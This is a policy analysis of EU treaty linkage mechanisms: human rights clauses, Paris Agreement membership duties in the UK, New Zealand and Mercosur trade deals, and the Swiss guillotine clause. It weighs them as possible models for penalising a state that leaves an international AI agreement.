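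If the consultations fail or the other government refuses to take part, the EU may adopt appropriate measures. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposes the measures, and the Council, where the member states' governments vote, decides whether to adopt them. The measures must be proportionate to the violation, and the EU must lift them once the reasons for them no longer exist.

Burundi shows how long this can take. Amnesty International's *Implementation of the EU Guidelines on HRDs in Burundi* (2019) describes growing pressure on human rights activists and journalists from 2014 onwards. The EU opened consultations in October 2015 and suspended all aid that passed through the government in March 2016. By April 2019, three years into the suspension, independent activists had almost disappeared from the country. The EU lifted the suspension in February 2022.

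### How often the EU has used the clause

Moberg counts 23 cases between 1996 and 2014 under the revised Lomé convention and Cotonou. Van Elsuwege and De Coninck, citing research for the European Parliament, report "some 24" and attribute them all to Cotonou. They found only one case after 2014, Burundi, in which the EU suspended financial support under a human rights clause. Adding Burundi to Moberg's count also gives 24, so their count probably includes the earlier Lomé cases. On either count, the EU has used the procedure only about once a year on average, in a group of almost 80 states.

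Most of the cases followed a coup or another sudden break with democracy, or the violent suppression of protests. For example, the EU opened consultations with Guinea-Bissau and the Central African Republic after coups in 2003. A coup happens openly and on a known date, so the EU doesn't need inspectors to establish that it occurred. In this respect, it resembles a formal withdrawal from a treaty more than secret cheating. The clause is much harder to apply to governments that weaken courts and newspapers over several years, because no single event forces the EU to decide.

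The EU mostly responded by suspending development aid or technical cooperation. Zamfir (2019) found in *Human rights in EU trade agreements*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that the EU had never activated the clause to suspend trade preferences under any trade agreement. This fits the theory of threats that also hurt whoever makes them. A donor that stops aid keeps the money, while a government that withdraws trade preferences raises costs for its own importers and invites retaliation against its exporters.

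*Aid Suspensions as Coercive Tools*, an analysis of the Cotonou cases, concludes that aid suspensions frequently achieved the EU's political aims. But the EU chose where to suspend aid, and it chose poor countries that depended on that aid. A state that can build frontier AI systems would feel much less pressure from such a penalty.

The EU has usually left its agreements with other partners in place and imposed sanctions separately. After security forces in Uzbekistan killed protesters in Andijan in 2005, the EU suspended technical meetings under its partnership agreement but kept the agreement in force. Its main response was an arms embargo and travel bans on officials. The EU also didn't formally suspend its partnership agreement with Russia after the annexation of Crimea in 2014 or the full invasion of Ukraine in 2022, although human rights are an essential element of that agreement too.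 According to Van Elsuwege and De Coninck, the EU has denounced only one agreement to punish a partner, its 1980 agreement with Yugoslavia.

They explain that sanctions can target the individuals responsible, which suspending an agreement cannot do. The Russian case also shows that a partner can face severe economic measures without anyone using the clause. An unused clause therefore doesn't mean that a state went unpunished, though it suggests the clause added little to the pressure on that state.

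### The EU–Israel Association Agreement

The EU's agreement with Israel has been the most serious test of whether the clause can be used to restrict trade. The Association Agreement, in force since 2000, gives Israeli goods preferential access to the EU market. Article 2 makes respect for human rights and democratic principles an essential element of the agreement. In May 2025, during the war in Gaza, a majority of member states supported a review of Israel's compliance with that article. The EU's diplomatic service reported indications of a breach in June.

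On 17 September 2025, the Commission put forward its *Proposal for a Council Decision on the suspension of certain trade-related provisions* (2025). Israeli goods could still enter the EU market, but would be charged ordinary tariffs instead of preferential ones. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the measure would affect about €5.8 billion of Israeli exports, and that Israel called the plans "morally and politically distorted". The Commission also proposed sanctions on Hamas, violent settlers and extremist Israeli ministers, and put most of its own bilateral support for Israel on hold (*Commission proposes suspension of trade concessions with Israel*, 2025).

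The Council can suspend the trade provisions by a qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany has nearly a fifth of the EU's population, so it needs only a few allies to block a decision. EU officials generally assume that suspending the whole agreement would require unanimity, but according to a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog (2025), a qualified majority would be enough, based on the wording of the EU treaty and court rulings. This argument has had no practical effect so far, because there aren't enough votes to suspend even the trade provisions.

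Agence Europe reports that after a successful vote, the Commission would notify the joint council that manages the agreement, and the suspension would take effect 30 days later. Companies could use that time to prepare, and an EU official hoped that further talks in that period might make the suspension unnecessary. The suspension would have no end date. The Council would need another qualified majority to restore the preferences, so a minority of governments could keep them suspended even if most members wanted to restore them.

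The proposal has not reached that stage. Belgium, Ireland, Slovenia and Spain have called for the agreement's immediate suspension, according to Amnesty International (2026). Spain pressed for this when foreign ministers met in April 2026. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said afterwards that she "didn't see the shifting of positions in the room", The News reports.

Some of the debate then moved to a narrower measure, a ban on trade with Israeli settlements in the occupied Palestinian territories. In July, Kallas said a full ban had the most support among member states, according to Euronews' *Full ban on settlement trade gets 'most' EU support, Kallas says* (2026). Germany's foreign minister preferred dialogue and insisted that all 27 governments had to agree to such measures, Globes' *Germany opposes EU trade embargo on settlements* (2026) reports. At their October summit, EU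 leaders condemned settlement expansion and warned companies not to bid for construction contracts there, according to Daily Sabah's *EU urges Israel to reverse illegal settlement plans, warns businesses*.

By 5 November 2026, almost fourteen months after the Commission's proposal, the Council had adopted only the sanctions on extremist settlers. An official from the EU's diplomatic service told the European Parliament's trade committee that the trade suspension remained "on the table" (News, *European lawmakers urge EU to ban trade in products*, 2026). Committee members accused the Commission of using the lack of a majority as an excuse for not proposing a ban on settlement goods. The committee's chair, Bernd Lange, pointed out that the Commission had proposed phasing out Russian liquefied gas without first checking whether enough governments would agree.

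A week later, campaigners submitted a citizens' initiative with 1,117,104 valid signatures calling for full suspension of the agreement. The Commission must reply by 12 May 2027 but does not have to propose anything, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU to review petition to suspend Israel agreement*.

### Cambodia's tariff preferences

The EU withdrew trade benefits from Cambodia over human rights, but it had granted them unilaterally through an EU regulation, so it didn't have to suspend a treaty. The benefits came from its Everything But Arms scheme, which lets the world's least developed countries export everything except weapons and ammunition to the EU without tariffs or quotas. WTO law limits how differently the EU can treat developing countries under such schemes.

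Cambodia's government banned the main opposition party, the Cambodia National Rescue Party, and charged its leader, Kem Sokha. The EU then reviewed the country's trade preferences for a year. In November 2019, the European Commission sent Cambodia a report on serious and systematic violations of political rights, according to the Commission's *Cambodia loses duty-free access to the EU market over human rights concerns*. In February 2020, the Commission decided to withdraw some of the preferences, and the tariffs returned on 12 August.

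The restored tariffs applied to some garments and footwear and to all travel goods and sugar. The Commission's *Trade/Human Rights* (2020) puts the affected trade at about €1 billion a year, a fifth of Cambodia's exports to the EU. EU imports of these goods rose in July 2020, as exporters hurried to ship them before the tariffs returned. They then fell relative to imports of goods that kept their duty-free access, so the penalty did reduce Cambodia's trade.

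It had much less effect on Cambodian politics. During the review, the Commission saw "tangible progress" on labour rights and on land disputes in the sugar sector. But *Partial withdrawal of EU's Everything But Arms trade preference*, from the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC), observes that a reform of Cambodia's union law, made as the withdrawal approached, still failed to meet key demands. The government also continued to bring charges against union leaders.

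The government did not give way on the central issue. Human Rights Watch (2020) urged it to lift the ban on the opposition party and drop the charges against the party's leader, Kem Sokha. It did neither, and in March 2023 a court sentenced him to 27 years of house arrest. The government made progress only before the tariffs returned, and only on issues that did not threaten its hold on power. A legal opposition did threaten it, and the government was prepared to accept an extra tariff on a fifth of the country's exports to the EU rather than allow one.

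The EU's own procedure also helps to explain why it acted against Cambodia but not against Israel.

| | Israel | Cambodia |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the trade benefits | Treaty between the EU and Israel | EU regulation |
| Exports affected | About €5.8 billion | About €1 billion a year |
| Who decides | The Council must approve the Commission's proposal | The Commission decides, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects |
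| If member states can't agree | The benefits continue | The benefits end |
| Outcome | No suspension by November 2026 | Partial withdrawal from August 2020 |

Supporters of suspending Israel's trade preferences have to assemble a large majority, while opponents of suspending Cambodia's would have had to assemble one in the Council or win a vote in Parliament. A divided Council would therefore have kept Israel's preferences in place but ended Cambodia's. The procedure isn't the only difference, since Israel is a closer and more valuable partner and the politics of the two cases have little in common.

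### Criticism and defence of the clauses

Critics mainly accuse the EU of applying the clauses selectively. *Policy vs practice* (Prickartz and Staudinger, 2019) finds that the EU is inconsistent about which agreements include a human rights clause and when it activates one. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, similarly criticizes the EU for singling out Cambodia among the countries with Everything But Arms preferences.

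Moberg examines how the EU damages itself by ignoring human rights violations. The EU describes human rights as universal and as a top priority of its foreign policy, so each violation it ignores looks like a judgement that some other interest matters more. He argues that invoking the clause was at first optional but has become close to an obligation, at least under EU law and as a matter of legitimacy. The basis for such an obligation in international law is much weaker.

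The clause can also be expensive to use. If the EU suspends its trade concessions, the other country may withdraw its own, and European exporters lose sales over a dispute they had no part in. Companies and their governments therefore have a reason to argue for dialogue instead. The EU has mostly avoided this cost by applying the clause to aid instead of trade.

Defenders of the clause think it should not be judged by the number of suspensions. The Commission regards it mainly as a way to promote dialogue and give partners reasons to improve. Zamfir adds that it gives human rights a firm legal basis in the relationship, so the EU can raise a partner's conduct as a matter both sides have agreed to discuss. A government may also change course during consultations, which makes a penalty unnecessary.

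This defence is difficult to test because nobody can observe the violations that the clause prevented. If the threat always worked, the EU would never need to carry it out, but the EU has often taken no action after serious violations, so successful deterrence can't explain most of its inaction. Van Elsuwege and De Coninck quote a coalition of human rights organisations as saying that the dialogues often resemble "a box-ticking exercise" in which the same concerns come up every year.

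Van Elsuwege and De Coninck favour clear benchmarks, a channel for complaints and a range of proportionate responses, with suspension or withdrawal as a last resort. Bartels would also widen the general exceptions in trade agreements, so that a party could restrict particular goods or investments to meet its human rights obligations without suspending anything. Both proposals would give the EU more options between a statement of concern and a trade penalty.

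### A discretionary link to an AI agreement

A clause copied from the EU's agreements would not cover lawful withdrawal from an AI agreement. Even the Vietnam version depends on a material breach, and a state that withdraws under an exit clause does not commit one. The drafters would have to name withdrawal as a separate ground for suspension, or make continued membership of the AI agreement an essential element.

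Withdrawal from the treaty would be as easy to identify as a coup, which removes one obstacle to using the clause, though probably a smaller one than it appears. The EU's review found indications of a breach by Israel within weeks, but the proposed response then stalled because governments disagreed about what to do. If a major AI power left the treaty, its trading partners would know immediately but could still spend a year disagreeing about how to respond.

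They would also have little time. The EU suspended aid to Burundi five months after opening consultations, and the consultations alone can last four months. Finke proposes a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an AI agreement, so a partner that followed the EU's procedure might impose its first penalty only after the departing state was free to start a larger training run. Members could begin consultations as soon as they receive notice, and agree in advance which benefits they would suspend on the day the withdrawal takes effect.

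A state considering leaving an AI agreement would judge the threat of suspension by whether similar threats had been carried out. The EU has often cut aid to small states after coups, but as of November 2026 it had not used its human rights clause to cut an important partner's trade preferences. A record like that might deter a powerful state that was only slightly tempted to leave, but probably not one that was strongly tempted.

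The same caution has kept the risk of collapse low. The EU has used the clause about two dozen times without ending Cotonou, and it has lifted penalties when it thought conditions had improved. Members of an AI agreement could try to keep the risk low too by first suspending benefits they can withhold with little harm to themselves, such as places in a joint research programme or subsidised computing time. These would be the nearest equivalent to aid, and would give a poorer member a reason to stay, but losing them would matter little to the United States or China.

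To strengthen the threat, the drafters could use the voting rule from the Cambodian case. The linked benefits would end when a withdrawal takes effect unless the remaining members voted to continue them. The departing state could then no longer rely on one or two friendly governments to protect its trade. But governments that wanted to keep the linked agreement would need a majority, and a determined minority could end it. The drafters would also have to decide what happens if the state rejoins. Under the procedure proposed for Israel, restoring the benefits takes a new vote, which a few governments could block, so a state considering rejoining the AI agreement couldn't be sure of getting them back.

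## Paris Agreement membership in EU trade agreements

The EU's agreement with Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, obliges the EU and four Mercosur states (Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay) to remain parties to the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. If Argentina left the Paris Agreement, it would be exercising a right under that treaty but breaking its commitment to the EU. The EU's human rights clauses apply only to breaches, whereas the Mercosur agreement also covers lawful exit from another treaty. This makes it the closest existing model for tying trade to membership of an AI agreement.

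The Paris Agreement itself requires little of its members. Each state sets its own target for cutting emissions, known as a nationally determined contribution, and submits a new one every five years. The treaty has no penalty for missing a target. After three years as a party, a state can leave by giving one year's notice. A state that leaves the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty under which the Paris Agreement was adopted, also leaves the Paris Agreement.

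### Three versions of the clause

Since 2019, the EU's trade agreements have included a commitment to "effectively implement" the Paris Agreement. *Strengthening the Paris Agreement through trade?* (Bertram and Van Coppenolle, 2024) shows how this commitment grew from a non-binding statement of shared intent into a binding duty. In 2022, according to *The Legal Significance of Trade and Sustainability Chapters* (Hoffmeister and Siemer, 2024), the European Commission decided that the Paris Agreement should become an essential element of EU trade agreements. The EU could then respond to a breach with trade sanctions.

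Article 764 of the EU's 2020 agreement with the United Kingdom requires each side to respect the Paris Agreement and refrain from anything that would "materially defeat" its object and purpose. Article 771 makes this duty an essential element of the partnership and of "any supplementing agreement" (EU Law Analysis, 2021).

Under Article 772, if one side considers that the other has seriously and substantially failed in its duty, it can call an immediate meeting of the Partnership Council, the joint body that manages the agreement. If they find no solution within 30 days, the complaining side may suspend or terminate all or part of the agreement. Eco-Business' *Q&A* notes that the text gives defeating the purpose of the Paris Agreement as an example of such a failure, so a party that reneged on its Paris obligations could lose the whole trade deal.

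Articles 764 and 772 don't mention withdrawal, so it is less clear whether leaving the Paris Agreement would be enough. The EU could argue that a state cannot respect a treaty it has left. The UK could reply that it had used the treaty's own exit clause and was still cutting its emissions. An AI agreement linked to a trade agreement in the same words would invite the same dispute. A departing state could promise to keep its training runs below the agreed limit, and its partners would have to decide whether to believe it before they knew whether its exit had defeated the agreement's purpose.

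The agreement with New Zealand, in force since May 2024, uses similar language. Each side must effectively implement the Paris Agreement, including its national targets, and must not materially defeat that treaty's purpose. According to *Key Insights into the Final EU-Mercosur Agreement* (Dupré and Kpenou, 2024), this duty appears in both the chapter on sustainable development and the final provisions. Complaints under the chapter go to a panel of arbitrators, and the complaining side may impose trade sanctions if the other ignores a ruling against it. Under the final provisions, a party can take "appropriate measures" on its own judgement. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement is again not listed as a breach.

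By contrast, Article 7.7 of the EU-Mercosur agreement requires each party to "remain a party, in good faith" of the UNFCCC and the Paris Agreement, and makes this requirement an essential element of the agreement (World Trade Institute, *EU - Mercosur Partnership Agreement*, 2026). According to the Commission's factsheet *Trade and Sustainable Development*, a party can suspend the agreement if another leaves the Paris Agreement or, in the suspending party's view, seriously breaches it.

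| | EU–UK | EU–New Zealand | EU–Mercosur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Respect the Paris Agreement and do nothing that materially defeats its purpose | Effectively implement it and do nothing that materially defeats its purpose | Remain a party in good faith |
| Is leaving enough to trigger the clause? | Arguable | Arguable | Yes |
| Who decides? | The complaining party | A panel or the complaining party, depending on the route | The complaining party |
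| Possible penalty | Suspension or termination of all or part of the agreement | Trade sanctions or other appropriate measures | Suspension of all or part of the agreement, but only towards the state that left |

Eckes and Krajewski (2025), in *How Sustainable is the EU-Mercosur Agreement?*, write that the UK and New Zealand provisions do not make the Paris Agreement an essential element. For the UK, this seems to be a mistake. They cite Article 401, which belongs to the trade rules, but Article 771 confers the status. The preamble to the Council of the European Union's *Trade and Cooperation Agreement* also lists the fight against climate change among the essential elements. They are still right that the UK and New Zealand texts describe a party's obligations in more detail, which makes it easier to identify a breach by a state that stays in the Paris Agreement.

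The UK clause is therefore stronger against a state that stays in the Paris Agreement but ignores it, while the Mercosur clause is stronger against one that leaves. An agreement linked to an AI treaty would need both provisions to cover breach and withdrawal.

### How the EU could suspend trade with Mercosur

On 17 January 2026, the EU and the four Mercosur states signed two agreements. The Partnership Agreement covers politics and trade and contains the climate duty, but every EU member state must still ratify it. The interim Trade Agreement contains the trade rules and applies until the Partnership Agreement replaces it. Companies could therefore have traded at lower tariffs for several years while the climate duty had no legal effect. Eckes and Krajewski warned of this in 2025, before the final text existed.

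The drafters closed most of that gap with an unusual provision. Article 23.6 of the interim agreement (Government of Brazil, *General and Final Provisions*) allows a party to act if the facts would amount to a violation of the Partnership Agreement's essential elements "if those provisions were being applied". The EU can therefore suspend trade benefits over a broken promise in an agreement that is not yet in force. Drafters linking a trade agreement to an AI agreement could do the same if the trade agreement was ready before the AI agreement had enough ratifications.

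Suppose Argentina gave notice on 1 March 2027 that it was leaving the Paris Agreement. It would cease to be a party on 1 March 2028. The EU could notify Mercosur that day of the measures it planned, and Mercosur could ask for a meeting of the Trade Council, a joint body, within 15 days. If the two sides did not reach a solution within another 15 days, the EU would be free to suspend benefits by 31 March 2028 at the latest, unless it agreed to extend the talks.

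That is much faster than the EU's procedure for African, Caribbean and Pacific states, and it would fit within the notice period Finke proposes for an AI agreement. But EU governments would still have to agree on the penalty, which they have failed to do over Israel.

The EU could not impose the penalty during the year of notice, at least not on the ground of withdrawal, because, as Eckes and Krajewski observe, a state that threatens to leave is still a party. The EU and that state could therefore use the year to bargain.

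The agreement also limits how severe the penalty can be. This summary of its general clause on violations relies on the negotiated text before legal review (Uruguay's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). As with the EU's human rights clauses, measures must be proportionate, and suspension is a last resort, reserved for "particularly serious and substantial violations", and may last only as long as necessary to resolve the problem. A country that left the Paris Agreement would clearly violate a duty to remain in it, but if it kept its climate policies, it could still argue that full suspension was disproportionate.

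If a Mercosur state violates the climate duty, the EU can suspend the agreement only towards that state, so Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay would not lose their trade benefits over a climate decision made in Argentina. After a violation of human rights or of the rules on weapons of mass destruction, however, the EU may suspend the agreement with the whole bloc where that is an appropriate way to redress the breach.

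This protection may be hard to deliver. Eckes and Krajewski point out that the agreement is built around two trading blocs, which makes it difficult to suspend for a single country. Dupré and Kpenou expect that if Argentina left the Paris Agreement, a full suspension would be politically unlikely and a partial one technically challenging. For a partial suspension, EU customs officers would have to separate Argentine goods from those of its neighbours, including Brazilian products with Argentine parts. An AI link that covered advanced chips might be easier to apply to one member of a bloc, if the seller could track where its chips went.

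The EU could also end the interim agreement with nine months' notice, without giving a reason. If it gave notice three months after Argentina announced it was leaving the Paris Agreement, the trade agreement would end at about the same time as Argentina's membership. But all four Mercosur states would lose their benefits, so ending the trade agreement would cost the EU far more than acting against Argentina alone, and would punish three countries that had stayed in the Paris Agreement.

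A footnote in the text published by Uruguay restricts the duty further. Unless the parties agree otherwise, references to the UNFCCC and the Paris Agreement exclude later amendments, successor agreements and decisions by their governing bodies. This protects states from having to accept rules they have not seen. The same exclusion could be a serious weakness for an AI agreement, because members would probably need to revise its limits as the technology changed. A state could reject the revised limits, remain a party to the original text and keep all its trade benefits.

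### Ratification and the court case

The EU and Mercosur began negotiating in 1999 and concluded the negotiations on 6 December 2024, according to a European Parliament summary. They had first announced a trade deal in June 2019. *La oportunidad de una cláusula ambiental de elementos esenciales en acuerdos comerciales* (Giles Carnero, 2021) recounts that the Parliament declared in October 2020 that it could not ratify the agreement as it stood. Fires in the Amazon and the Brazilian government's climate policy had strengthened opposition in Europe.

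The EU therefore asked for further commitments on climate and deforestation in the talks of 2023 and 2024. In return, Mercosur obtained a new rebalancing mechanism, which lets a party seek compensation if the other's measures substantially reduce the trade benefits it was promised, even when those measures break no rule. Eckes and Krajewski fear that the mechanism will discourage the EU from adopting new climate laws. The EU had to make concessions elsewhere to secure its link to the Paris Agreement, and governments that want a trading partner to accept an AI clause can expect to do the same.

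On 21 January 2026, four days after the signing, the European Parliament voted by 334 to 324 to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the agreements comply with the EU treaties. If the Court finds that they don't comply, they cannot enter into force unless the parties amend them or the EU changes its own treaties. The Commission went ahead with the interim agreement in the meantime. According to its page *EU-Mercosur Partnership Agreement and interim Trade Agreement*, the two sides have provisionally applied it since 1 May 2026, and the Partnership Agreement was still awaiting full ratification as of late August.

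The climate duty already has practical force, but the penalty for breaching it will grow as tariffs fall. The EU imported about €56 billion of goods from the four Mercosur states in 2024 and exported about €55 billion to them. The agreement will eventually remove duties on 92% of Mercosur's exports to the EU, but the EU is phasing out its industrial tariffs over ten years, so a state that left the Paris Agreement in the first year would lose only the early reductions and the prospect of later ones. European exporters would also have a lot to lose from retaliation, because the EU sells almost as much to Mercosur as it buys.

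### Disagreement over the clause's force

Eckes and Krajewski consider the Mercosur clause vague and think it adds little to what states already owe under international law. They consider "remaining a party" a very low bar. They think the EU is highly unlikely to suspend the agreement, or even credibly threaten to, over a failure to cooperate on climate. Climate Action Network Europe, a coalition of environmental groups, commissioned their analysis, but the EU's record on human rights supports their prediction. They also compare the clause with the EU's tariff preferences for developing countries, some of which depend on ratifying and implementing environmental treaties. The EU has occasionally withdrawn these preferences, but apparently never over a climate or environmental treaty.

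The words "in good faith" complicate this assessment. According to the Commission, they prevent a state from staying in the Paris Agreement while undermining it. Eckes and Krajewski find that reading reasonable, and suggest that the EU could invoke the clause if a state submitted a weaker climate target than its previous one. Because the EU makes the first judgement about whether a violation has occurred, a vague duty gives it more discretion than a precise one would, but it gives the accused state equal scope to dispute that judgement.

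The Commission goes further and claims that the clause would apply if Brazil failed to keep its pledge to halt illegal deforestation. Eckes and Krajewski call this "very optimistic". The Paris Agreement requires states to pursue their targets but not to meet them, and it sets lower expectations for developing countries than for rich ones. If Brazil tried to meet its target and missed, it would be difficult to show that it had stopped being a party in good faith.

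They also object in principle to using a trade agreement as a "lock-in clause" for a treaty with very different aims, which they see as in tension with a state's sovereign freedom to leave a treaty. The objection is weaker here because Argentina and Brazil accepted the duty voluntarily and can leave the trade agreement with nine months' notice. It is more serious when the trade is too valuable for a country to realistically give up, which is also when a link gives the most leverage.

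Other lawyers think the clause matters even if it never leads to suspension. *Climate Change and Biodiversity as an Essential Element*, an article in the European Foreign Affairs Review, accepts that the legal text is "designed not to be used in practice" but argues that making climate action an essential element changes the nature of the whole trading relationship, because it signals to both sides that trade depends on a shared goal. If so, officials may raise climate policy in ordinary trade meetings, and a government planning to leave the Paris Agreement will know that leaving also reopens its trade relations.

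Such a signal has little effect if a government believes that the EU will never act. Hoffmeister, who headed the legal department of the EU's diplomatic service, and Siemer compare two disputes under the EU's trade agreements with South Korea and Ukraine. They conclude that the practical effect of sustainability commitments depends less on their legal status than on the political will to carry them out. Bertram and Van Coppenolle expect the Paris commitment to strengthen climate cooperation if it has enough political backing.

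### Brazil and Argentina

Jair Bolsonaro became president of Brazil in January 2019, before the clause existed. His government played down climate change and raised the possibility of following the United States out of the Paris Agreement, Giles Carnero writes. The EU and Mercosur were then close to a trade deal. In June 2019, President Emmanuel Macron said that France would not sign it if Brazil left the Paris Agreement. The EU and Mercosur announced the deal that month, and Brazil stayed in the Paris Agreement throughout Bolsonaro's presidency.

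Bolsonaro may have had other reasons to stay, and remaining a party did not stop deforestation from rising. But the episode suggests that the EU had leverage without any clause, because it had not yet granted the benefits. Hoffmeister and Siemer describe a similar case in Vietnam, which significantly improved its labour code in November 2019, before its trade agreement with the EU was ratified. Withholding a signature doesn't disrupt existing trade, so a government's own exporters have less reason to object. Once the agreement applies, the EU needs the clause to recover some of that leverage.

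Argentina is a better test. In November 2024, President Javier Milei's government withdrew its negotiators from the UN climate conference in Azerbaijan on the third day. About three weeks later, it and the other Mercosur governments concluded an agreement with the EU that obliges Argentina to remain in the Paris Agreement in good faith. Dupré and Kpenou ask how credible that commitment can be when the government had just walked out of the conference. The Global Policy Forum's *Why the EU–Mercosur agreement is bad news for global sustainability* reports that Marita González, technical secretary of Mercosur's Economic and Social Forum, was also sceptical about the sustainability chapter during the negotiations because two of the four Mercosur governments had turned away from global sustainability policy.

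In early 2025, after the United States had announced its second exit, members of Milei's government said Argentina might leave too. Argentina was still a party when it signed the trade agreements in January 2026. The clause may have helped, since leaving would have endangered a deal that Milei wanted. However, Argentina's Congress had approved the Paris Agreement by law, so Milei might have needed its consent to leave. He also had little to gain from leaving, because the treaty lets Argentina choose its own target and imposes no penalty for missing it.

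Argentina was probably only slightly tempted to leave the Paris Agreement, so even a doubtful threat could have deterred it. But a country in an AI agreement with strict limits on training runs might gain a military or commercial lead by leaving, and a penalty that was enough to keep Argentina in could easily fail to deter that country.

### The United States

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Its first withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, and it rejoined in February 2021 under President Joe Biden. President Trump ordered the second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026. The EU could not suspend a trade agreement in response, because it has never had a free trade agreement with the United States, but it could have refused to negotiate new trade benefits until the United States returned.

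Some European governments wanted to tie trade to membership of the Paris Agreement during the first US withdrawal. In April 2019, the Council authorised the Commission to negotiate with the United States on industrial tariffs. France voted against, arguing that the EU should not open trade talks with a country that was leaving the agreement. Belgium abstained, and the other governments approved the talks.

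The EU offered far more during the second withdrawal. In a joint statement of August 2025, seven months after Trump's order, it promised to abolish its tariffs on American industrial goods, while the United States set a ceiling of 15% on its tariffs for most European goods. The statement does not require the United States to belong to any climate treaty. Its provisions on energy and climate mostly favour the United States. The EU expected its companies to buy US$750 billion of American oil, gas and nuclear products by the end of 2028, and said it would consider more flexibility in its carbon border charge, which applies to imports such as steel and cement.

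On 7 January 2026, Trump announced that the United States would leave the UNFCCC as well. The EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, called the decision regrettable. The EU did not add a climate condition to its pending trade deal with the United States. On 17 January, it signed the agreement under which Argentina or Brazil could lose its trade benefits if it took the same step.

Bargaining power explains much of the difference. Mercosur wanted better access to the European market, so the EU could set conditions. With the United States, the EU was trying to avoid higher tariffs on its own exports, and it might have lost the tariff ceiling it had negotiated if it had made a demand about the Paris Agreement. A European government that wanted to tie American trade benefits to an AI agreement would be in the same position.

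The EU was able to hold up the deal. Later in January 2026, the European Parliament froze its work on the tariff cuts over Trump's threats concerning Greenland, a territory of an EU member state. The US withdrawal from two climate treaties had not provoked a comparable response.

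## The EU–Swiss guillotine clause

Switzerland belongs to neither the EU nor the European Economic Area, which extends the EU's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Swiss voters rejected joining the Area in December 1992, by 50.3% to 49.7%. Their government then negotiated access to the market subject by subject and signed seven agreements with the EU in June 1999. A guillotine clause ends all seven if either side gives notice to end one. The Swiss have since voted several times on proposals that could have triggered the clause, so there is more evidence about this link than about most others.

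### Seven agreements with one exit

The agreements, known together as Bilaterals I, took effect on 1 June 2002. They cover:

- free movement of persons
- air transport
- road and rail transport
- trade in agricultural products
- mutual recognition of conformity assessment, which spares exporters a second round of product tests
- government procurement
- scientific and technological cooperation

The first agreement, the *Agreement on the free movement of persons* (EUR-Lex, 2021), lets Swiss and EU citizens live and work in each other's countries. Under Article 25, either side can end it by notifying the other, without giving a reason. All seven agreements then cease to apply six months after the other side receives the notice. Nobody has to find a breach, judge whether the penalty is proportionate or vote on whether to impose it.

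The clause binds both sides equally. If the EU wanted to end free movement with Switzerland, it would lose the other six agreements too.

Much would survive a collapse. Under Article 23, individuals keep the rights they have acquired, so an Italian engineer living in Zurich would not have to leave. The 1972 free trade agreement is outside the package, so most industrial goods would remain free of tariffs.

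Notice of termination or non-renewal triggers the guillotine, but the expiry of an agreement does not. The research agreement expired at the end of 2002, according to the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA)'s *The main bilateral agreements between Switzerland and the EU*, and the other six stayed in force. Switzerland has since had to negotiate its place in each new EU research programme, so the EU can withhold that place without endangering the package.

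The EU wanted the clause because it feared that Switzerland would keep only the agreements it liked. Free movement of labour was the most sensitive of the seven, as Dawn's *Swiss take quantum leap with EU economic pacts* reported when they took effect. Without the clause, Switzerland could have ended free movement after a few years and kept its access to EU markets. The EU could have responded by ending other agreements, but it makes such decisions slowly, and Switzerland might have counted on EU governments failing to agree, as they have over Israel's trade preferences. Under the clause, the other agreements end automatically, without EU governments having to agree.

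The free movement agreement had an initial term of seven years and would continue indefinitely unless either side objected before the term ended. An objection would have ended the whole package of agreements. In February 2009, Swiss voters approved continuing free movement and extending it to Bulgaria and Romania, with 59.6% in favour.

### The immigration vote of 2014

On 9 February 2014, 50.33% of voters approved an initiative "against mass immigration", a constitutional amendment proposed by the right-wing Swiss People's Party. The majority was 19,302 votes. The amendment required annual quotas on residence permits and priority for Swiss nationals in the labour market. It gave the government three years to renegotiate any treaty that conflicted with these requirements.

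Quotas would have breached the free movement agreement, but the amendment did not order the government to end it. The guillotine clause takes effect only when a party gives notice to end an agreement, so the vote did not trigger it. Voters could support quotas and hope the EU would accept them.

The EU was not legally obliged to accept them, because any revision of the agreement requires both sides' approval. Article 14 provides for relief in case of "serious economic or social difficulties", but the decision belongs to a joint committee that acts by mutual agreement, which gave the EU a veto. The EU insisted that access to the single market depended on free movement, and it still held that position in July 2016.

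The EU did not give notice either. It put pressure on Switzerland through research and student exchanges, after a dispute about extending free movement to Croatia, which had joined the EU in July 2013. The Swiss government had negotiated the extension before the vote, but afterwards concluded that the new constitutional article prevented it from signing.

Within three weeks of the vote, the EU downgraded Switzerland's status in its research programme, Horizon 2020, and barred scientists based in Switzerland from applying for European Research Council grants. Swiss researchers had won €1.27 billion in EU funding between 2007 and 2012. Switzerland regained partial access later in 2014, but full membership depended on its extending free movement to Croatian citizens. The EU set the same condition for Swiss participation in the Erasmus+ student programme, and Switzerland created its own exchange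 scheme instead.

The Swiss government signed the extension in March 2016. On 16 December, parliament passed a law without quotas to implement the 2014 vote. The law required employers to give priority to job seekers registered in Switzerland, including foreigners, where unemployment was above average. The government ratified the Croatian extension the same day, and Switzerland rejoined Horizon 2020 in full on 1 January 2017.

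The Commission cautiously welcomed the law. The People's Party called it "a betrayal of voters' wishes". Switzerland had kept all seven agreements by not implementing most of a constitutional amendment.

The guillotine and the research penalty both pushed parliament towards this result. The timing doesn't show how much each contributed, because the three-year constitutional deadline was also about to expire. The research penalty was already costing universities money, which gave them a reason to press for a settlement. The guillotine would have caused losses later, and only if quotas led one side to give notice.

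### What a collapse would cost

Estimates of the package's value have grown over time. In 2002, Swiss officials thought the agreements could add 2% to the country's economic output within five years, Dawn reported. Losing the agreements could cost Switzerland more than that forecast gain, because companies have since built their supply chains and recruitment around them.

After the 2014 vote, the Swiss government commissioned two research firms, Ecoplan and BAK Basel, to estimate the cost of losing the whole package. Their studies, published in 2015, compared the Swiss economy in 2035 with and without the agreements. Ecoplan used a general equilibrium model, which calculates how prices, wages and trade adjust to one another across industries. BAK Basel used a macroeconomic model and also allowed for Switzerland becoming less attractive to investors.

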